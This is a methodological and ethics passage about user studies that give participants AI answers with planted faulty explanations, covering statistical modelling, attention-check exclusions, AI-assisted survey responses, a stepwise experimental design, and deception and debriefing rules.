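A mixed model handles both cases. It estimates the effects of interest, such as noise, together with a separate adjustment for each person and each question. For decisions to accept or reject, the model can also estimate d′ and the criterion:

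z(chance of accepting) = a + b × correct + g × noisy + h × correct × noisy + person + question

Here "correct" is +½ for a correct answer and −½ for an incorrect one, and "noisy" is 1 for a noisy explanation and 0 for an accurate one. The terms then have direct meanings:

| Term | Meaning | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Willingness to accept with accurate explanations (−c) | 0.64 |
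| b | d′ with accurate explanations | 0.78 |
| g | Change in willingness to accept because of noise | −0.51 |
| h | Change in d′ because of noise | About 0 |

The person and question terms account for some people accepting more answers than others and some answers being more convincing. When participants see both accurate and noisy explanations, researchers should also let the effect of noise vary from person to person. Otherwise a few people who react strongly could make the average effect look more certain than it is. Fitting the model to everyone's decisions together also avoids calculating d′ from only five answers at a time.

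### Conditions that real users do not face

Łajewska and colleagues made their irrelevant caveats easy to spot, but many faults in real systems are harder to spot. Researchers could use some faults that are easy to spot and some that are hard, and ask a separate group only to find them. If 90% of that group find a fault and only 20% of the main participants do, most of the participants who missed it could have found it but did not look. If only 25% of the separate group find it, the fault was hard to see.

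Participants also learn from what they have already seen. In the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people kept betting less after a run of confident errors, even when the AI's confidence was informative again. In the search experiment, someone in a noisy condition reached the tenth answer after nine faulty explanations, so a low rating might reflect the earlier faults more than the current one. Random ordering spreads this effect over the questions but does not remove it. Researchers can include the number of earlier noisy explanations in their statistical model, or analyse the first noisy explanation separately. Using only each person's first rating in the search experiment would also have made the ratings independent, but would have discarded nine-tenths of them.

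A participant who sees several odd explanations may guess that the study is about faulty explanations and start looking for them. Mixing a few noisy explanations with many accurate ones makes this less likely. Researchers should wait until participants have made their decisions before asking any question about faults, and then ask them what they thought the study was about.

People may check less when mistakes have only minor consequences. In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, higher pay for correct answers reduced over-reliance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice lowered accuracy and made people less willing to suspend judgement. In that experiment, however, raising the stakes did not significantly change either effect (p = 0.576 and p = 0.312), although it did reduce how much the advice raised people's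 confidence. Researchers can't assume that a bonus will make people check, so they should vary its size and measure the effect.

Many experiments make the AI wrong about half the time, which gives researchers enough errors to study. It can also make a noisy explanation look beneficial. The acceptance rates in the worked example lead to these shares of correct decisions:

| AI's accuracy | Accurate explanations | Noisy explanations |
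|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 65% |
| 80% | 76% | 68% |

As with the random hedges, caution stops helping once the AI is accurate enough, in this case when it is right more than about 57% of the time. The AI systems in the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues were right 77% of the time on average. People may also stop looking for faults they rarely meet, and an experiment with frequent errors would not show this. Researchers can address these problems by using a realistic error rate and recruiting more people, or by giving different groups different error rates. Cohen and colleagues set their AI's accuracy at 60% by selecting questions rather than altering the model's answers, which at least keeps the errors natural.

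### Who answers the survey

Łajewska and colleagues discarded 113 of 273 submissions (41%) because participants failed attention checks. Some exclusions were surely necessary, since random answers reveal nothing about explanations. But the discarded participants may also have been the least likely to check. *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising* cites evidence that people who fail attention checks are more likely to speed through surveys. Real users skim too, so removing everyone who skims makes the sample look more careful than the public.

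The possible bias is large. Suppose 30% of the 160 accepted participants noticed a fault, and none of the people behind the 113 rejected submissions would have. If each submission came from a different person, only 18% of all 273 people would have noticed.

The checks came after every answer, so they may also have taught participants to read more closely. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites some research finding that attention checks make people deliberate more and other research finding no effect on their responses.

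Researchers should report results with and without the excluded participants, and give the number of exclusions in each condition. If noisy explanations confuse people into failing the attention checks, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) used attention checks as one of several signs of quality. It kept two participants who had failed one of three checks, because their other answers were coherent.

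A newer worry is that participants may have an AI tool answer for them. A language model might find a planted fault that the participant never saw, or write fluent praise for an explanation the participant never read. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and logged their typing and pasting. They suspected AI help with written answers in under 10% of responses in some groups on the recruitment platform Prolific, and in over 80% on another platform, Mechanical Turk, but they could not confirm this.

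A 2026 preprint led by Andrew Gordon found much less. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Gordon works for Prolific, which funded the study and built the detector. Outside researchers cannot test the detector.

The two studies looked for different things. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who use a language model to help with their answers from AI agents that complete whole surveys. Xu and Malkin found many suspected cases of people using such help, but no agents. Gordon's team was looking for automated responses, and thinks that most of those it flagged came from old-fashioned scripted bots. The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI agent could complete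 surveys undetected, but Rothschild and colleagues argue that nobody has shown such agents distorting real surveys on a large scale. Gordon also co-wrote that reply, and another co-author has advised Prolific.

Participants' use of language models is the more immediate problem for studies of noisy explanations, because the best evidence that participants checked is often what they wrote. Xu and Malkin cite an earlier estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models in a summarising task. Łajewska and colleagues recruited on the same platform, so some of the general praise in their participants' comments could be machine-written, though the comments don't prove it.

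Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and pasted text after getting participants' consent. On Prolific, none of 50 participants were suspected of using AI after simply being asked not to, but blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the data. Researchers could also repeat part of an online study in person, where they can see who is answering.

### A stepwise design

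The 2024 study combined several faults, and its correct answers carried a caveat only when the caveat was irrelevant. A better experiment would avoid these problems by changing one component at a time and measuring both reliance and fault detection.

1. Prepare 24 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. For every answer, write one accurate explanation and four others that each have a single fault, in the reason, the source, the confidence level or the caveat. Include a caveat in every explanation, so that only its relevance varies.
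2. Have independent annotators confirm each fault, and have a separate group search for the faults to measure how hard they are to find.
3. Assign each participant to one component. Make the AI right on 16 questions and wrong on eight, and put the fault in six explanations, four beside correct answers and two beside incorrect ones. Rotate the versions so that every question appears in all of them across participants.
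4. Pay participants for each correct decision to accept or reject an answer. Record whether they open sources, and have another group answer the questions without the AI.
5. After the last decision, hide the screen and ask whether anything was wrong with the information that came with the answer, and what. For this question, use a correct answer with a noisy explanation for half of the participants and an accurate one for the rest.
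6. Then tell participants that some explanations contain faults and have them search a new set. This shows whether those who missed the fault earlier were able to find one.

With 200 people for each component and acceptance rates like those in the worked example, the experiment could estimate the change in d′ to within about 0.18, assuming the decisions are independent. Researchers should write down the mixed model before collecting data and use simulations to refine the sample size.

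The fifth step makes it possible to interpret individual decisions. Suppose the last answer is correct but the display shows low confidence:

| | Accepts the answer | Rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that the confidence is too low | Noticed the fault and discounted it | Noticed the fault and held it against the answer |
| Reports no fault | Probably ignored the confidence level | Probably believed the confidence level |

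Some people in the right-hand column would have rejected the answer anyway. We can estimate roughly how many from the rejection rate among participants who saw the same answer with accurate confidence. Each person can also give only one unprompted report, because everyone knows about the faults after the question.

Once researchers know what each fault does by itself, they can combine the ones that have an effect. For example, if a noisy source and mismatched confidence each lower acceptance, a second experiment can cross them to test whether people who catch one fault become more likely to catch the other.

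## The ethics of showing participants false explanations

Researchers who want to know whether participants check explanations unprompted cannot tell them beforehand which ones are false. Participants therefore agree to a study without knowing its most important feature, and some may leave it believing things the researchers know are false.

### When a noisy explanation deceives

Suppose researchers show participants a correct AI answer with a made-up confidence level of 20%. If they say the system calculated that number, they are lying. If they show it without comment, they conceal where it came from. If they warn participants that the AI can make mistakes, the warning is true, but participants will assume that any mistakes are the system's own.

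Athabasca University's *Principle E*, a commentary on the 1982 ethical principles of the American Psychological Association (APA), similarly distinguishes between concealing information from participants and misinforming them. According to the commentary, the dilemma with deception is that people might have refused to take part if they had known the truth. The same is true of concealment, but researchers can at least tell participants that they are withholding something.

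The 2024 search experiment did more than withhold information from participants. Its textual explanations described the percentage as "the system confidence in the provided response", although the researchers had chosen every number by hand, even for the accurate explanations. Unless the instructions described the system as simulated, all 128 people who saw explanations got a false impression of what it could do.

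Noisy explanations can also give people false beliefs about the subject of the question.

| Noisy component | Possible false belief about the subject | Possible false belief about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Symmetry is typical of Art Nouveau | The AI used symmetry to identify the style |
| Source | This passage supports the answer | The AI based its answer on this passage |
| Confidence | This correct answer is probably wrong | The AI is unsure of this answer |
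| Caveat | The information is out of date | The AI detected a problem with the date |

Telling participants afterwards that the AI was simulated corrects the beliefs in the right-hand column, but they could still think that Art Nouveau buildings are symmetrical.

### What the rules require

*The Belmont Report* (National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, 1979) sets out the principles behind much of US research ethics. It allows researchers to withhold information from participants only if doing so is truly necessary for the research, any undisclosed risks are minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing participants when appropriate. Researchers must also answer direct questions truthfully, so they cannot claim that a real AI produced made-up confidence levels if a participant asks.

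The National Commission distinguishes disclosure that would invalidate a study from disclosure that would only inconvenience the researchers. Telling participants which confidence levels are wrong would invalidate a test of whether they notice. But researchers could probably say that some features of the study will remain secret until the end without ruining the test, and the Commission considers such a notice sufficient in many cases.

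The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, covers studies that federal departments conduct or support. In the Department of Health and Human Services' version, *45 CFR § 46.104* (2020) exempts "benign behavioral interventions" from most requirements. The participants must be adults who agree in advance, and the study must meet one of three conditions that protect their privacy. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, and unlikely to have a significant lasting ill effect. If researchers deceive participants about the nature or purposes of the study, the exemption applies only if participants knew they would be misled and agreed to it.

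A researcher might argue that a false statement about architecture does not deceive anyone about the nature or purposes of a study. A federal advisory committee's examples, in a recommendation published by HHS (2017), don't settle the matter. In one, students try to solve a word puzzle that has no solution. The committee considered the study exempt as long as the students agreed to take part and the data were anonymous, but it did not discuss whether hiding the puzzle's impossibility was deception. In another, a member of the research team poses as a prospective date and rejects each student. The committee did not consider this study exempt, even though the students knew that the researchers were withholding something, because many of them would probably feel ashamed or humiliated.

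A false description of a bird is more like the puzzle than the staged rejection. A false explanation of a participant's medical symptoms could be much more upsetting, and researchers could not assume it was benign. The committee advises researchers to consider debriefing "as appropriate" in exempt studies that involve deception, so the exemption does not guarantee that participants will learn the truth.

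The APA's current ethics code is stricter. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study has significant prospective value and no effective nondeceptive alternative is feasible. They may not deceive people about research they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. They must also take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know about. Researchers who wrote the false explanations know which misconceptions to look for.

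Most studies of noisy explanations come from computer science, where many researchers publish with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The ACM (2021) policy on human participants requires authors to follow the principles of informed consent and justice, minimise potential harms and ensure that the benefits justify any risks. The policy has no specific rule on deception or debriefing, but it refers authors to the Belmont Report and the Common Rule. It also warns that research can be unethical even where no local law prohibits it. Penalties for violations include retraction.

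ACM published the 2024 search experiment, so its policy applied. The Common Rule probably did not apply, even though all the participants were in the United States, because Norwegian and Australian research councils funded the study. Łajewska and colleagues state in a footnote that their institution does not require ethics approval for this kind of study. Under the ACM policy, researchers remain responsible for a study's ethics even when their institution decides not to review it. The paper does not mention a consent procedure or a debriefing. The researchers may have provided both, but readers can't tell whether participants learned that some explanations were false.

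Such gaps are common in AI research. McKee (2023) estimates in *Human Participants in AI Research* that about 9% of papers at recent meetings of two leading AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, collected original data from people. Fewer than a quarter of those papers confirmed that the research had independent ethical review.

### Benefits and harms

The case for showing participants noisy explanations is that it exposes a few people to a small, brief harm to protect many others. People who use real AI systems already encounter wrong sources and misplaced confidence. If designers learn that users never notice a certain kind of fault, they can stop relying on users to catch it. Researchers can learn how people respond to a correct answer with a false reason only by showing them one, either written for the study or taken from a model's mistakes.

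The strength of this argument depends on the study's design. The 2024 experiment combined three faults, so its participants risked being misled by all of them, but the researchers learned less than they could have by testing one fault at a time. A study that is too small may likewise mislead people without answering its question. Both the National Commission's test of necessity and the APA's test of value therefore give researchers an ethical reason to fix weaknesses that might otherwise seem purely statistical.

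The harm depends largely on the topic. A false belief that a warbler has a grey head will probably do no harm, but one about a medicine or an election could affect what someone does next. The search experiment included political topics such as Black Lives Matter. Half of its 160 participants read ten answers containing planted errors, bias or omissions. The 32 of them who saw these answers with high stated confidence had the most reason to believe something untrue.

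Participants may also leave with a distorted view of AI. In the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people learned to be cautious from the AI's confident errors. If they carried that caution over to a more reliable real system, the experiment would have made them worse at using it. A scripted AI that is always right could instead make participants too trusting of real systems.

Deception may also damage trust in research. A person who learns that one study's explanations were fake may look for tricks in later studies, even those that contain none. This would harm other researchers as well as participants, and it would affect studies of noisy explanations more than most because they depend on participants not suspecting a manipulation. How often this happens is unclear, and it may depend on whether participants think the researchers had a good reason for the deception.

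False explanations can cost participants money, too. In the betting game, people who had seen five confident errors earned about 54 cents less than the control group over the remaining 45 questions. Researchers can make up this loss in full by paying everyone the bonus they would probably have earned with accurate explanations.

### Payment and rejection of crowd workers

The National Commission warns against selecting participants simply because they are easily available or easy to manipulate. Crowd workers are easy to recruit. There is also a scientific reason to study them, because they are plausible users of a search assistant, but they have little power to object to how researchers treat them.

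Workers in the pilot of the 2024 experiment complained about the pay and the length of the task, and the researchers raised the payment from $3 to $4. They paid this amount for successful completion and rejected workers who failed at least four of the ten attention checks. The paper does not state outright that these workers received nothing. If all 113 discarded submissions went unpaid, the workers lost $452, while the researchers paid $640 for the 160 submissions they accepted.

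A rejection can cost a worker more than $4. To qualify for the study, workers needed an approval rate above 97% and more than 5,000 approved tasks. Suppose a worker has had 5,001 of 5,155 tasks approved:

5,001 ÷ 5,155 ≈ 97.01%

After one more rejection, the rate is 5,001 ÷ 5,156 ≈ 96.99%, and the worker no longer qualifies for studies with the same requirement.

Planted errors make it harder to justify rejecting workers who fail an attention check. If the options for a deliberately wrong answer included a sentence more accurate than the best summary, a worker who knew the topic might have chosen it and been penalised for using that knowledge.

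Researchers can exclude a participant's data from their analysis and still pay that person. They can also screen workers before the main task, so that those they turn away don't spend time on the full study. In their later study, Łajewska and Balog gave 50 workers a short qualification task and invited the 36 who answered at least four of its five questions correctly.

Rejected workers also need a debriefing, because they saw the same false explanations as everyone else and some may have believed them.

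### Whether debriefing corrects false beliefs

Debriefing is supposed to leave participants no worse informed than before the study. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (2024) points out that ethics boards in the United States require debriefing statements despite little evidence that they work.

A simple correction may not be enough. People can keep using false information in their reasoning after someone has corrected it, even when they remember and accept the correction. Psychologists call this the "continued influence effect". A participant could agree that symmetry is not a feature of Art Nouveau and still hesitate a week later over an asymmetrical building in that style.

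The most relevant large study, *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023), had encouraging results. It followed up 1,547 people a week after they had read fake news stories about COVID-19 and received a detailed debriefing. Their false beliefs and false memories about the stories had declined, and the stories' small initial effects on which health measures they planned to take had disappeared. This last result is the most relevant to continued influence because it concerns what people intended to do as well as what they said they believed.

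A decline over a week could also be due to forgetting. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare debriefed participants with others who had waited a week without a debriefing, which would leave those people misinformed about a disease in the meantime. Greene and Murphy also found that participants became less likely to believe or "remember" fake stories they had not seen before, which forgetting can't easily explain. But the change is an improvement only if participants continued to believe true stories.

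In studies of false memory, researchers convince people that something happened to them when it didn't. *Unringing the bell* reports that a very small number of participants still had a false memory or belief three days after a debriefing. Of the 123 original participants, 22 (18%) did not answer the follow-up survey, and the researchers acknowledge that people who resented the deception may have been less likely to respond. Because of these missing responses, the results don't rule out that the debriefing failed for a sizeable group, although people who had formed a false memory or belief were no more likely to drop out than others.

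People can know that an event did not happen and still seem to remember it, so correcting a belief may not remove the memory behind it. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, 20 people watched doctored videos that appeared to show them doing things they had never done. After the debriefing, they no longer believed in the fake actions more than in other actions they had not performed, but their memories did not fully follow this pattern.

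These studies corrected striking falsehoods, but noisy explanations are usually duller. People may forget them sooner, though they may also find them harder to correct. A participant who has read 20 explanations and is told only that "some of them were wrong" doesn't know which beliefs to give up, and might discard an accurate reason and keep a false one. A better debriefing would show every affected answer again with the correct explanation beside it. For the Art Nouveau building, that means confirming the style, withdrawing the claim about symmetry and pointing out the curving ornament instead.

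These corrections matter because false reasons may affect what people learn from a study, as participants' descriptions of the styles in the architecture experiment suggest.

Online participants may also skip the debriefing, since they have little reason to read another page once they have finished the paid work. Suppose a false health claim convinces 15% of 400 participants, 80% of those it convinced read the debriefing, and the debriefing corrects 90% of the people who read it:

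400 × 15% = 60 people convinced

60 × 80% × 90% ≈ 43 people corrected

About 17 people still believe the claim. With a perfect debriefing, 12 would still believe the claim because they never read the page. If everyone read the existing version, only 6 would. Researchers can make this more likely by putting the corrections before the final payment code and asking a short question about each one. People who close the study halfway through will still miss the corrections unless researchers contact them separately.

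### What the alternatives lose

Under the APA code, researchers must consider whether they could answer their question without deception. Several study designs reduce or avoid deception, but each has a different drawback.

| Design | What it avoids | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing that some explanations are wrong | Deception about the faults | A measure of whether people check unprompted |
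| Using a model's own errors | Invented output | Control over which faults occur with which answers |
| Using fictional topics | False beliefs about the real world | Checking against prior knowledge |
| Using only truthful explanations | False explanations | Any test of whether people catch them |

Telling participants in advance that some explanations are faulty changes what they do, because people who expect faults will search for them. The study then tests whether people can find the faults when warned, which is useful for training or for testing a warning. A vaguer notice that the researchers will explain some features of the study later should have less effect. Researchers could measure the difference by giving half of the participants the vague notice and half a specific one, then comparing how often each group rejects correct answers that come with noisy explanations.

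Researchers who use a model's own errors can describe the system honestly, but they have little control over a small set of outputs. In the study of factual questions by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, for example, natural contradictions appeared only in explanations for wrong answers. Researchers can gain some control by choosing from a larger set, as Warren and colleagues did for certainty and Morrison et al. did for descriptions and photographs of birds. A model's own error can still mislead participants as much as one a researcher wrote, so participants still need corrections. They may also think the selected errors are typical of the model unless researchers tell them otherwise.

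When a study uses fictional topics, such as an invented painting in an invented vault, participants will not act on the false information outside the study. In the betting game, however, participants could not check answers about such topics before they learned the outcome. Researchers could supply fictional documents for participants to consult, some of which contradict the AI's explanation. This would test whether people compare an explanation with evidence, though they may try less hard if they know the facts are made up. It would not show whether people use what they already know, and participants could still form false beliefs about the AI.

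### Truthful explanations only

Łajewska and Balog avoided false explanations. For each of 30 questions, they prepared a high-quality answer and a weaker one, which either covered a single aspect of the topic or came from a language model's memory without sources. Participants rated which of the two they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations that truthfully disclosed each answer's strengths or weaknesses. For example, one explanation stated that the answer had "no traceable origin", and another listed a topic the answer had left out.

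Participants chose the better answer as more trustworthy in 165 of 300 comparisons with explanations (55%), compared with 84 of 300 without them (28%). In 69 cases, they switched from the weaker answer to the better one:

| Type of explanation | Switches to the better answer, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Links from each statement to its source | 27 |
| List of supporting passages | 23 |
| Notice of missing aspects | 19 |

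Only 21 people made the 300 comparisons, and the six who completed all five versions of the task made 180 of them, or 60%. Everyone judged the pair without explanations first, and no group judged the same pair twice without explanations. Some people might have changed their minds on a second look, or guessed that the new information was meant to change their minds. Still, the increase is large, and the explanations described fairly clearly what was wrong with the weaker answers.

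The design has another ethical advantage besides avoiding false explanations. Participants first saw a weak answer without warning, but they then learned of its weakness from the explanation. The second stage therefore partly served as a debriefing, though telling participants that an answer has no source doesn't correct any errors in it.

The design cannot show whether people would catch a false explanation, because believing the explanations and checking them led to the same choice. Someone who simply accepted that an answer had no traceable source would prefer the other answer, and so would someone who checked the claim and found it to be true. A participant's comment that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions" suggests that some people considered whether an explanation was relevant, but it doesn't show that they considered its accuracy.

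To distinguish participants who take explanations at face value from those who check them, researchers would have to make some explanations misleading. They could attach the notice about having no traceable origin to the well-sourced answer, and put that answer's supporting passages beside the answer that came from the model's memory. Participants who trusted the explanations would then move towards the weaker answer. Those who read the passages could discover that the passages did not support the answer beside them. Researchers could run this version with fictional topics and documents, tell participants at the start that some information may mislead them, and show them the correct pairings at the end.
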